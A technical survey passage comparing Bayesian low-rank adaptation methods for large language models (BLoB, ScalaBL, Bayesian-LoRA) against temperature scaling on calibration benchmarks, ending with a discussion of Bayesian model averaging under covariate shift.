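Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, adapted Bayes by Backprop to LoRA. Every entry of the adapter matrix $A$ gets an independent Gaussian posterior with mean $M_{ij}$ and standard deviation $\Omega_{ij}$. The other matrix, $B$, remains a point estimate that gradient descent trains in the usual way. At each step the method draws a matrix $E$ of standard Gaussian noise and computes

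$$h=W_0x+B\,(M+\Omega\circ E)\,x ,$$

then backpropagates the gradient to $M$, $\Omega$ and $B$.

The two matrices get different treatment because LoRA starts with $B=0$ so that the adapter initially leaves the pretrained model unchanged. This holds for every draw if only $A$ is random, but if $B$ were random too, it would hold only on average and each draw would disturb the network. When Wang and colleagues gave both matrices the same noise, training broke down on all six datasets. Sharply reducing the noise in $B$ fixed this, but on the small Winogrande set the NLL was 0.80, compared with 0.63 when only $A$ was random.

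Because the Gaussians are independent, component $k$ of $Ax$ has variance $\sum_j\Omega_{kj}^2x_j^2$, which depends only on the squares of the inputs. The layer therefore has to give the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ the same variance, as in the earlier two-weight example. Multiplying by $B$ then confines the noise to the output directions the adapter can reach, at most 8 out of 4,096 for a rank-8 adapter in Llama-2-7B.

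With a zero-mean Gaussian prior of standard deviation $\sigma_p$ on $A$, the KL penalty is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\sum_{ij}\big(M_{ij}^2+\Omega_{ij}^2\big)-\sum_{ij}\log\Omega_{ij} .$$

The part containing $M$ is ordinary L2 regularisation. The part containing $\Omega$ is smallest at $\Omega_{ij}=\sigma_p$, so it widens the posterior until the training loss offsets this effect. Wang and colleagues prove that the whole expression equals the KL divergence for the full weight matrix under a suitable prior. However, that prior's covariance contains $BB^\top$, so the prior changes as training changes $B$.

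### How quickly the posterior widens

BLoB starts with posterior standard deviations between 0.00125 and 0.0025, while its prior has a standard deviation of 0.2. The posterior would have to widen 80 to 160 times to match the prior, and the main experiments last only 5,000 steps. The usual way of keeping a standard deviation positive, $\Omega=\log(1+e^\rho)$, is too slow for this because a step in $\rho$ barely changes $\Omega$ when $\Omega$ is near zero. BLoB uses $\Omega=G^2$ instead. In a test with the KL penalty alone, this form converged in about 5,000 steps, while the usual one took nearly 100,000.

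The timing of the penalty matters too. In a cycle of $K$ batches, BLoB gives batch $i$ the share

$$\lambda_i=\frac{2^{\,i-1}}{2^K-1}$$

of the KL penalty. The last batch carries half of it and the last seven carry 99%, so for most of the cycle the adapter simply fits the data. Blundell and colleagues had used the reverse order.

A standard ELBO counts the KL penalty once per pass through the training data. BLoB counts it once per $100N^{\pi/8}$ questions, where $N$ is the size of the training set. That is about every 1,265 questions for the small Winogrande set ($N = 640$) and every 3,640 for BoolQ ($N = 9,427$). Relative to the standard ELBO, this halves the penalty on Winogrande and multiplies it by 2.6 on BoolQ. The scaling is meant to make the posterior widen at a similar rate on every dataset within a fixed number of steps, and the exponent does not come from Bayes' rule.

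The final width therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the data. Wang and colleagues also varied the prior's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.25, changing the learning rate for the KL penalty in proportion, and found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In practice the prior works partly as a calibration setting, much like the tolerance in TFB.

### Gains from the mean and from averaging

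The main test follows the multiple-choice protocol of Yang and colleagues with Llama-2-7B. These are averages over the six datasets:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 77.7% | 0.181 | 1.53 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.3% | 0.173 | 1.43 |
| Bayes by Backprop on $A$ | 75.6% | 0.152 | 1.06 |
| Laplace-LoRA, rerun | 76.8% | 0.118 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 78.7% | 0.121 | 0.69 |
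| BLoB, average of 10 samples | 77.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 |

Using only BLoB's mean weights achieves 84% of its reduction in NLL and raises accuracy by a point. Averaging predictions over ten posterior samples then loses that point of accuracy but accounts for just over half of the reduction in ECE. IVON showed a similar pattern on ImageNet.

The comparison with ordinary Bayes by Backprop shows how much the schedule and the choice of $\Omega=G^2$ matter. Both methods put independent Gaussians on $A$, but BLoB's NLL is half that of Bayes by Backprop. On the small Winogrande set, Bayes by Backprop reached only 56.5% accuracy and varied widely between runs.

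Stopping earlier achieves much of the same improvement on small datasets. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained for five passes through the data instead of 5,000 steps, with twice the maximum learning rate. On the small Winogrande set, this lowered the ordinary adapter's NLL from 3.17 to 0.82, which is 93% of the reduction BLoB achieved in the main test, with nearly the same accuracy. BLoB's NLL was still lower, at 0.65, and its ECE was 0.104, compared with 0.196 for the ordinary adapter. On BoolQ, five passes was more training than 5,000 steps, and the ordinary adapter's NLL rose from 0.32 to 0.67 while BLoB's stayed at 0.31. BLoB is much less sensitive to the length of training, which is useful when there are no held-out data for choosing a stopping point.

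Wang and colleagues did not test temperature scaling. Yang and colleagues fitted a single temperature and got an average ECE of 0.064 and an NLL of 0.60, not far from BLoB's results, but their adapters were about two points less accurate than BLoB's. A fairer test would fit a temperature to BLoB's own mean weights. If that matched the ten-sample average, users could keep the extra accuracy and run the network once.

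The ensemble baseline also has a problem. On BoolQ, three adapters with averaged logits had an NLL of 0.57, while a single ordinary adapter had 0.32. NLL is a convex function of the logits, so averaging the logits cannot raise it above the members' average NLL. The members must have averaged at least 0.57, much worse than the single adapter. On OpenBookQA, the ensemble's ECE and NLL in one of the paper's tables are also listed under the adapter trained with weight decay in another, and vice versa. These results are weak evidence that BLoB beats a properly trained ensemble.

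BLoB lengthened training by 10–18% and used 2–13% more memory. With ten samples, it took 193 seconds to predict answers to the Winogrande test questions, compared with 17 seconds for an ordinary adapter. Laplace-LoRA took 311 seconds and used 44 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14 for BLoB. Yang and colleagues measured a small memory overhead for Laplace-LoRA, but only during fine-tuning and curvature estimation. Prediction also needs gradients of the logits for every question.

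The results were less favourable with RoBERTa-base, a much smaller pretrained text model. BLoB's accuracy on CoLA was 80.9%, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary adapter and 84.8% for Monte Carlo dropout, which also had a lower NLL. Wang and colleagues suspect that the small model underfitted the larger datasets.

### ScalaBL: eight random numbers per layer

ScalaBL, the method of Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, keeps both $A$ and $B$ as point estimates and inserts a random vector $s$ of length $r$ between them:

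$$h=W_0x+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A\,x,\qquad s=\mu+\sigma\circ\epsilon .$$

ScalaBL is based on the singular value decomposition, which TFB also uses. It learns the two sets of directions as ordinary weights and puts the posterior on the scale factors that join them.

A layer in Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-weight model, has inputs of length $d=3584$. At rank 8, BLoB adds a standard deviation for each entry of $A$, or $8\times3584=28{,}672$ numbers. ScalaBL adds eight means and eight standard deviations, or 16 numbers. The adapters cover 57 layers, so BLoB adds about 1.6 million numbers in total and ScalaBL adds 912.

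This saving matters less than the ratio suggests, because 1.6 million numbers stored at 32 bits each take only 6.5 megabytes, very little next to a model with 7 billion weights. The main computational burden is running the network ten times per question, and Samplawski and colleagues acknowledge that ScalaBL does not reduce it.

A more important difference is where the noise appears. If $a_k$ is row $k$ of $A$ and $b_k$ is column $k$ of $B$, ScalaBL adds the noise

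$$\sum_k b_k\,\sigma_k\epsilon_k\,(a_k^\top x).$$

ScalaBL randomly scales each component of the adapter's response up or down. If the adapter does not respond to an input, so that every $a_k^\top x$ is zero, ScalaBL adds no noise at that layer. For example, with $a_1=(1,1)$ and $x=(1,-1)$, the first component adds no noise, while BLoB would still add some. An input unlike the fine-tuning data might produce this lack of response, so ScalaBL has no built-in tendency to become less certain about unfamiliar questions.

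Its prior also controls less than it seems to. Doubling $s_k$ and halving $a_k$ leaves the prediction unchanged, and the ELBO puts no prior on $A$ or $B$. Training can therefore choose whatever scale minimises the KL penalty under the standard Gaussian prior. At the best scale, the penalty for one component is

$$\frac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{\mu_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}\right).$$

The penalty depends only on the ratio of mean to noise, so it favours noisy components but does not limit the size of the adapter. It is 1.15 at a ratio of 3 and 0.35 at a ratio of 1.

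Samplawski and colleagues used BLoB's training procedure on the same six tasks, with these average results for Qwen2.5-7B over eight random seeds:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 87.9% | 0.101 | 0.88 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 88.2% | 0.090 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.155 | 0.47 |
| BLoB | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.29 |
| ScalaBL | 87.6% | 0.040 | 0.30 |

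Neither ScalaBL nor BLoB improves accuracy over the ordinary adapter. ScalaBL's calibration is nearly as good as BLoB's, even though it uses eight random numbers per layer instead of 28,672, so BLoB's advantage in calibration probably does not come from learning how uncertain each weight is. A suitable overall amount of noise during training and prediction may be enough. The comparison does not include a single fitted temperature, which would have helped to test this.

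With Qwen2.5-32B, the ensemble was more competitive. It averaged an NLL of 0.26, against 0.25 for BLoB and 0.27 for ScalaBL, and had higher accuracy than either. It requires training three adapters but needs only three model runs per question instead of ten. Laplace-LoRA did not fit on the 80-gigabyte graphics card.

### Bayesian-LoRA: small random matrices

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both $A$ and $B$ random but generate each from a much smaller matrix. For $A$, the method draws a $9\times9$ matrix $U$ and computes

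$$A=T_r\,U\,T_c+\lambda\,\Sigma^{1/2}\epsilon .$$

The matrices $T_r$ and $T_c$ expand $U$ to the size of $A$, and the last term adds Gaussian noise to every entry. $B$ has its own $U$ and its own expansion matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the 81 entries of $U$ control the 36,864 entries in the mean of a rank-9 $A$.

The construction comes from sparse Gaussian processes, with $U$ in the role of the function values at the inducing points. Here, though, the Gaussian process describes the entries of a weight matrix. Its kernel does not compare questions, so nothing in the design makes predictions return to the prior on unfamiliar ones. Lin and colleagues say that Gaussian processes and LoRA share a functional form but are not algebraically equivalent.

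To allow $U$ a more flexible distribution than independent Gaussians, the method passes a Gaussian draw $U_0$ through a normalising flow. This is a learned, invertible function whose effect on probability density is easy to compute:

$$\log q(U)=\log q_0(U_0)-\log|\det J(U_0)| ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of the function's derivatives. Doubling a single number, for example, spreads its distribution over twice the range and halves the density. The flow in Bayesian-LoRA is autoregressive, meaning that the transformation of each entry in a row depends only on earlier entries. This makes $J$ triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal.

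The ELBO has a penalty for $U$ and another for the noise scale $\lambda$. The second equals $\tfrac12(\lambda^2-1-2\log\lambda)$ per adapter weight, which is zero at $\lambda=1$ and 3.0 at $\lambda=0.03$. The settings cap $\lambda$ at 0.03 and the penalty pushes it towards this cap, so the cap may determine the posterior's width more than the data do. The settings also multiply the KL penalty by 0.2.

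### Ordinary LoRA as a limiting case

If the distribution of $U$ shrinks to a point and $\lambda$ goes to zero, $A$ and $B$ become fixed matrices and Bayesian-LoRA becomes an ordinary adapter. Lin and colleagues tested this on OpenBookQA by training with almost no variance and no flow. A separate ablation removed only the flow, so the two together suggest what each part contributes:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
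|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 77.7% | 0.098 | 0.71 |
| Near-zero variance, no flow | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.70 |
| Normal variance, no flow | 79.0% | 0.058 | 0.58 |
| Normal variance, one flow layer | 81.6% | 0.057 | 0.49 |

Restoring the variance accounts for nearly all of the improvement in ECE and over half of the improvement in NLL. The flow mainly raises accuracy. This would be good evidence that the randomness itself helps, provided all four versions had the same training settings, but Bayesian-LoRA used label smoothing and the paper does not report whether the near-zero-variance run did.

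### Label smoothing and the borrowed baselines

Label smoothing trains a model to give the right answer a probability slightly below 1. With a smoothing factor of 0.1 and two options, the target is 0.95 for the right answer and 0.05 for the wrong one. Ever larger gaps between the logits then no longer reduce the training loss.

Smoothing could lower NLL substantially. A model that answers 68% of two-option questions correctly, always with 0.95 confidence, has an NLL of 0.99. On the small Winogrande set, the ordinary adapter's NLL is 2.75 and Bayesian-LoRA's is 0.79, so in this idealised case smoothing alone would achieve 90% of the reduction. ECE would improve much less, to 0.27. The effect would be weaker if the smoothing spread the 0.1 over the whole vocabulary instead of the answer options, since the wrong option would then receive only a tiny share.

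Lin and colleagues write that all methods shared the same settings, including label smoothing of 0.1. This is doubtful, because nearly all their baseline figures, including the standard deviations, exactly match results published earlier by Yang and colleagues or Wang and colleagues. BLoB's listed settings include no label smoothing, and Yang and colleagues describe standard fine-tuning with default settings. Lin and colleagues most likely copied the baseline figures and applied label smoothing only to Bayesian-LoRA.

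Other differences would also affect the comparison. Bayesian-LoRA adapts the queries, keys and output layer, while the earlier papers adapted the values instead of the keys. It keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation NLL, whereas the corresponding figures from Yang and colleagues come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. It scores the text of each option by its average log probability per token, while the earlier papers compared the logits of single answer tokens. Dividing a four-token option's score by four lowers confidence much as a temperature of 4 would.

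With these reservations, the average results on the six tasks with Llama-2-7B are:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 75.9% | 0.180 | 1.42 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 77.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 78.0% | 0.050 | 0.56 |

The paper's headline 84% reduction in ECE comes from the small Winogrande set, where ECE fell from 0.308 to 0.049. On the same set, Bayesian-LoRA's NLL of 0.79 is worse than temperature scaling's 0.68. A perfectly calibrated model cannot have an NLL above 0.69 on two-option questions like Winogrande's. Bayesian-LoRA must therefore have made some errors with very high confidence, which ECE largely hides because it averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

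Training settings can matter more than the choice of Bayesian method. When Lin and colleagues tuned Bayesian-LoRA's learning rate and weight decay, its NLL on the small Winogrande set fell from 0.79 to 0.55. Temperature scaling, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB differ from one another by only 0.05 on that set.

The Qwen3-14B experiments do not use borrowed figures, because the earlier papers did not test this model. On ARC-Challenge, Bayesian-LoRA lowered ECE from 0.043 to 0.033 and NLL from 0.43 to 0.27 compared with ordinary LoRA, with almost the same accuracy. On OpenBookQA, ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034 and NLL from 0.39 to 0.31, while accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.4%. These gains are more believable, but the paper includes no temperature-scaled baseline and does not report whether the ordinary adapters were trained with label smoothing.

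Bayesian-LoRA took 23% longer to train than ordinary LoRA and barely increased memory use. Prediction took 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four.

### Other places to put the randomness

IVON, the optimiser from the GPT-2 experiments, can learn a Gaussian for every entry of $A$ and $B$. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on commonsense questions by 1.3 points over AdamW and lowered ECE by 5.4 percentage points. The accuracy gain is more interesting because temperature scaling cannot produce it.

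C-LoRA (2025) lets the adapter's distribution depend on the input. Its results on the six tasks, as listed by Lin and colleagues, average 75.3% accuracy, an ECE of 0.049 and an NLL of 0.58. Its calibration is about the same as that of BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA, but its accuracy is two to three points lower.

Three proposals from 2026 move the randomness further from the individual weights. DALorRA masks rank components at random, which in ScalaBL's notation means setting some entries of $s$ to zero. This is a form of dropout, so the most important baseline is ordinary Monte Carlo dropout at a tuned rate. The second proposal combines orthogonalised adapters with a variational last layer. If only that layer is random, the rest of the network runs only once per question, and the natural comparison is with a last-layer Laplace approximation. The third applies variational inference to the router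 of a mixture-of-experts model, which selects the subnetworks that process each token. Random routing can represent uncertainty about which subnetworks to use, but not about what each of them has learned.

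## An independent benchmark with cheap baselines

Most comparisons of Bayesian adapters come from the inventors of one of the methods, and several leave out temperature scaling. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues ran nine methods, including temperature scaling, in one code base. On the usual question sets, an ordinary adapter with one fitted temperature gave probabilities about as good as the best Bayesian adapters did. It needed one run of the network per question instead of ten, but also extra labelled questions.

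Four of the benchmark's five authors also developed ScalaBL, so the benchmark is independent only of the other methods' developers. Their conclusion about temperature scaling is more believable because it goes against their own interest.

### Nine methods under the same conditions

The benchmark covers the ordinary adapter, the same adapter with weight decay (MAP) or with a fitted temperature, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten adapters, Laplace-LoRA, TFB, BLoB and ScalaBL. The models are five text-only Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and three Qwen3-VL models, which also accept images, with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights. Adapters have rank 8 and normally train for 5,000 steps of four examples each. The sampling methods average ten predictions, and the results are means over four random seeds.

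The benchmark reports the Brier score as well as accuracy, ECE and NLL. To compute it, take the difference between the model's probability for each option and the outcome (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), then sum the squares. Giving each option on a two-option question a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5. A few very confident errors affect the Brier score much less than NLL, because the Brier score cannot exceed 2 and NLL has no upper limit.

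Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code and did not retune them. This is even-handed, but it is a weak test of L2 regularisation. With the AdamW optimiser and a typical learning rate of 0.0001, their weight decay of 0.01 would shrink a weight by only 0.5% over the whole run. It changed the results little. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's NLL on OpenBookQA was 0.34 with weight decay and 0.35 without.

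### Datasets with little left to learn

Their main criticism of earlier tests is that fine-tuning barely improves the model. They call the possible improvement "headroom" and measure it by comparing the 8-billion models before and after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
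| Winogrande, small | 640 | 0.511 | 0.760 | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 0.387 | 0.842 | 2.007 | 0.294 |
| SLAKE | 1,681 | 0.789 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.980 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 0.673 | 0.966 | 1.918 | 0.092 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 0.502 | 0.513 | 1.749 | 4.757 |

The gain on ARC-Challenge is seven more correct answers out of 1,172, but the benchmark's detailed results list the fine-tuned accuracy as 0.912, which would mean no gain. Samplawski and colleagues found similarly little room for improvement on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ, so the problem affects four of the six usual test sets.

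Low headroom matters because a posterior over an adapter's weights covers only uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge the model learned almost nothing in fine-tuning, and the pretrained model was already overconfident. A model with 91.2% accuracy that always gives its chosen answer 91.2% probability and splits the rest evenly among the other three options has an NLL of 0.39. The pretrained model's NLL was 0.947. A Bayesian adapter that lowers that NLL is mostly recalibrating the base model's existing predictions.

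Circuit Logic, in which the model works out whether a random logic circuit outputs true or false, leaves much more to learn. Measuring from the base model's accuracy of 38.7% exaggerates the gain from fine-tuning, because that accuracy is worse than guessing. Several adapters trained on a different version of the task scored exactly 61.3% on the circuits with every seed. Since 38.7% and 61.3% add up to 100%, 61.3% of the circuits probably share one answer and the base model nearly always gave the other. Fine-tuning gains 45 points over the base model, but only 23 over always giving the common answer.

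More room for improvement did not by itself give the Bayesian methods an advantage. On Circuit Logic, the ordinary adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model had an NLL of 0.294, compared with 0.311 for BLoB and 0.356 for ScalaBL. On SymbolicRegressionQA, which asks which of four formulas produced a plotted curve, the figures were 0.092, 0.102 and 0.141, respectively. With 10,000 training examples in each set, the ordinary adapters were already well calibrated.

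Results were more encouraging on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. ScalaBL raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51.3% to 58.4%, and the two smaller models gained about four points each. Temperature scaling cannot improve accuracy. However, the test has only 315 questions, and the ensemble of ten gained nearly as much.

### One temperature against a posterior

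On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling matched BLoB at almost every model size:

| Qwen3 size | NLL, ordinary | NLL, temperature | NLL, BLoB | NLL, TFB | ECE, ordinary | ECE, temperature | ECE, BLoB | ECE, TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.213 | 0.782 | 0.741 | 0.909 | 0.209 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.110 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.637 | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.535 | 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
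| 4 billion | 0.613 | 0.292 | 0.294 | 0.429 | 0.073 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| 8 billion | 0.350 | 0.221 | 0.217 | 0.268 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| 14 billion | 0.281 | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.188 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

At 1.7 billion weights and above, the NLLs of BLoB and temperature scaling differ by at most 0.004. TFB has a higher NLL than temperature scaling at every size, although a looser tolerance for its added noise might have narrowed the gap. At 14 billion weights, the ensemble (0.131) and ScalaBL (0.134) did better than any method in the table.

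BLoB did better on the two ARC sets. On both, its NLL was lower than that of temperature scaling at four of the five model sizes, the exception being 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion model on ARC-Easy, for example, it was 0.114 against 0.144. Laplace-LoRA did very badly on these sets with larger models. On ARC-Easy at 14 billion, it raised ECE from 0.017 to 0.408 while answering 97% of the questions correctly, so it was extremely underconfident.

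Winogrande has more headroom, and its small training set is where a posterior should help most:

| Qwen3 size | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, BLoB | NLL, temperature | NLL, BLoB | ECE, temperature | ECE, BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.574 | 0.501 | 0.726 | 0.694 | 0.135 | 0.016 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.597 | 0.534 | 0.746 | 0.691 | 0.162 | 0.038 |
| 4 billion | 0.711 | 0.727 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.138 | 0.099 |
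| 8 billion | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
| 14 billion | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.531 | 0.576 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, BLoB learned nothing, but it has the lowest ECE of all nine methods because it gives both options about even odds and is right half the time. With the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, temperature scaling has the lowest NLL of the nine, while BLoB has slightly higher accuracy and lower ECE.

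### The price of a validation set

Yang and colleagues argue in favour of Laplace-LoRA that temperature scaling needs labelled data that the adapter has not trained on. The Winogrande test does not account for this requirement. Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 labelled questions, 47 times as many as the adapter trained on. Anyone with that many labels would do better to train on them. With 10,234 training questions, the ordinary adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model reached 85.9% accuracy and an NLL of 0.362, compared with 76.0% and 0.583 when it was trained on 640 questions and temperature-scaled.

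Fitting a temperature takes far fewer labels. If one temperature can describe a model's overconfidence, estimating it from $n$ questions raises the expected NLL by only about $1/(2n)$ above the best possible value, or 0.005 for 100 questions. On OpenBookQA, the validation set had 500 questions and the training set 4,957, so the comparison there is reasonably fair. With only 640 labelled questions in total, setting aside 100 would noticeably shrink the training set but is still feasible.

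The validation questions must also resemble the test questions, and on Winogrande they probably didn't. For adapters trained on the 10,234 questions, temperature scaling made NLL worse at all five model sizes. At 1.7 billion parameters, NLL rose from 0.650 to 0.694. A temperature fitted on 30,000 similar questions should not raise NLL, because the fit could have returned $T=1$, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Most likely, the validation questions were easier, which made the fitted temperature too low. If so, the Winogrande results understate how much temperature scaling can help with a suitable validation set.

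### Questions with the same logits

Another reply is that a posterior, unlike a single temperature, can give different confidence to questions with the same logits. The most direct test would be to compare AUROC, which the benchmark does not report.

The Brier score is indirect evidence because it depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On OpenBookQA, BLoB and temperature scaling have almost the same scores, 0.135 and 0.138 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.109 and 0.110 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so there is no sign that adjusting confidence question by question helped.

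On the small Winogrande set, the 14-billion model has a better Brier score with BLoB (0.306 against 0.331) but a worse NLL (0.576 against 0.531). This could happen if BLoB gives better probabilities on most questions but makes a few errors with very high confidence. A temperature fitted to BLoB's averaged predictions might reduce the confidence of those errors and keep the better Brier score. Samplawski and colleagues did not test this combination, since they applied temperature scaling only to the ordinary adapter.

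### Ten runs per question

Every sampling method in the benchmark runs the whole network ten times per question, and they all ran at similar speeds. They draw their samples one after another, so their peak memory is about the same as an ordinary adapter's. Laplace-LoRA, which needs gradients for every test question instead, was also slower than an ordinary adapter, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's.

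Where memory allows, a larger model is a much better use of the same computation. Ten runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model take roughly as much arithmetic as one run of a 14-billion-parameter model, although the larger model needs about eight times the memory for its weights. On OpenBookQA, BLoB with the smaller model had 81.6% accuracy and an NLL of 0.506, while the larger model with a fitted temperature had 94.6% accuracy and an NLL of 0.158.

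Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier will probably find it simpler to collect a validation set and fit a temperature. They see more promise for Bayesian adapters when training data are scarce, inputs are noisy, or the model helps choose which examples to label. They name BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL as the most promising methods. Including TFB is hard to reconcile with its result on the small Winogrande set, where its NLL with the 8-billion-parameter model was 1.867, far worse than the 0.693 from giving both answers equal probability.

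### Do other comparisons agree?

The closest check is *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Sahin, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), from a Purdue University group that invented none of the nine methods. The group reran all nine on 4-billion-parameter models with the benchmark's own code. On OpenBookQA, every method's NLL was within 0.015 of the original result. Temperature scaling had an NLL of 0.293, BLoB 0.299 and ScalaBL 0.285. Because the rerun used the same code, it confirms that the results are repeatable but would not reveal a mistake in the code.

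BLoB did better on SLAKE, a set of yes/no questions about medical scans. Its NLL was 0.242 and its ECE 0.021, compared with 0.278 and 0.036 for temperature scaling. In the original benchmark, BLoB also beat temperature scaling on SLAKE at this size, but temperature scaling was slightly ahead with the 8-billion-parameter model.

Sahin and colleagues tested their own method, which draws posterior samples by adding noise to gradient steps and limits the influence of unusually large gradient errors. It had the highest accuracy on both datasets and the lowest NLL on OpenBookQA, 0.264, but its ECE on SLAKE, 0.051, was worse than that of temperature scaling. These results again come from the method's developers, and the version they ran uses AdamW in place of the step-size rule in their convergence proofs.

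A comparison by a method's inventors is more informative when a rival method does better. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025), which introduced BayesLoRA, reported that BLoB was better calibrated than BayesLoRA but less accurate on almost every task.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), an earlier study, supports the benchmark's finding about temperature scaling. It compared four ways of adjusting a fine-tuned model's predictions. Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and a variational last layer. The variational layer came last even with 50 samples per prediction.

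The ranking of the Bayesian methods is less settled. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested them on realistic data that differed from the training set. Ensembles did not give their usual improvement for fine-tuned large language models. A last layer trained with Bayes by Backprop was the most accurate by a wide margin, while SWAG was the best calibrated.

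## Tests under distribution shift

The test questions in the comparisons so far mostly came from the same source as the training data. In use, a model also receives questions on new subjects, new formats and damaged inputs, and uncertainty about the weights ought to matter most there. A Bayesian model might answer more of the shifted questions correctly, give better-calibrated probabilities on them, or detect that the data have shifted. Each of these benefits needs separate evidence. In the published tests on adapters, calibration usually improves, but rescaling the logits with a single temperature often improves it as much. The effects on accuracy are inconsistent, and detection has been tested very little.

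### A weight the data never touch

There is also a theoretical reason to expect averaging to do harm. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, consider an input feature that is zero in every training example. The network always multiplies this feature's weight $w_u$ by zero, so the likelihood depends only on the remaining weights $w_r$. If the prior treats $w_u$ as independent of the rest, then

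$$P(w_u,w_r\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid w_r)\,P(w_r)\;\times\;P(w_u),$$

and the posterior for $w_u$ is the same as its prior. MAP training, or an L2 penalty, sets the weight to the prior's peak at zero. The Bayesian average keeps the prior's full width.

Suppose the prior on $w_u$, the unused feature's weight, is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The familiar features give "yes" a logit of 2, and the unused feature takes the value 3 at test time. The MAP model sets $w_u$ to 0 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.88. Under the posterior, the feature adds noise $3w_u$, with variance 9, to the logit. Averaging over this noise lowers the probability of "yes" to about 0.72. The more likely answer is "no" in a quarter of the posterior samples, but it is still "yes" after averaging.

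Here, averaging only lowers the prediction's confidence, which is reasonable for an input unlike anything in the training set. Likewise, in Bayesian linear regression and Gaussian-process regression, the prediction's mean stays the same and only its spread grows.

Accuracy suffers when the noise passes through a nonlinear layer. For example, a model might have ten hidden ReLU units that should be off for this input. Each has an incoming sum of −2 and lowers the logit for "yes" by its output. The unused feature adds independent noise of variance 9 to every sum. A ReLU removes the negative values and keeps the positive ones, so each unit outputs 0.45 on average, instead of the zero it outputs in the MAP model. The average logit falls from 2 to about −2.5, and roughly three-quarters of the samples give the wrong answer.

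The argument extends from features that are always zero to any linear combination of the inputs that is constant in training. The posterior then keeps its prior in the corresponding direction, as in the earlier two-weight example, where the exact posterior kept its full prior variance for the input $(1,-1)$.

On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, an average of HMC samples classified 44% correctly, while a MAP network classified 69% correctly, although HMC was more than five percentage points better on clean photographs. Random noise was particularly damaging because it changes an image in every direction, including directions that never varied in the training data. A cold posterior improved results on some kinds of noise but worsened them on other corruptions.

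Cruder approximations lost less accuracy. On handwritten digits with added noise, Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracies of 70.6% for MAP, 62.5% for a factorised variational posterior and 43.2% for HMC. The factorised posterior's independent Gaussians cannot give one combination of weights its full prior variance while keeping the other combinations narrow, so they miss much of the harmful spread. They do not avoid that spread when a single feature is always zero. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is roughly a MAP solution.

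### A prior fitted to the inputs

The proposed repair makes the prior narrow wherever the training inputs do not vary. For the first layer's weights, it uses a Gaussian with covariance

$$\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The labels play no part in it. In the worked example the unused feature has zero variance in training, so its weight gets a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the noise in the logit falls from 9 to 0.09, and the probability of "yes" returns to 0.88.

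This prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with changes in brightness, which shift all the pixels together, and on low-contrast CIFAR-10 photographs the Bayesian average still did worse than MAP. A model that ignores the strange feature keeps its accuracy, but its confidence no longer reflects that the input is unusual, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a warning.

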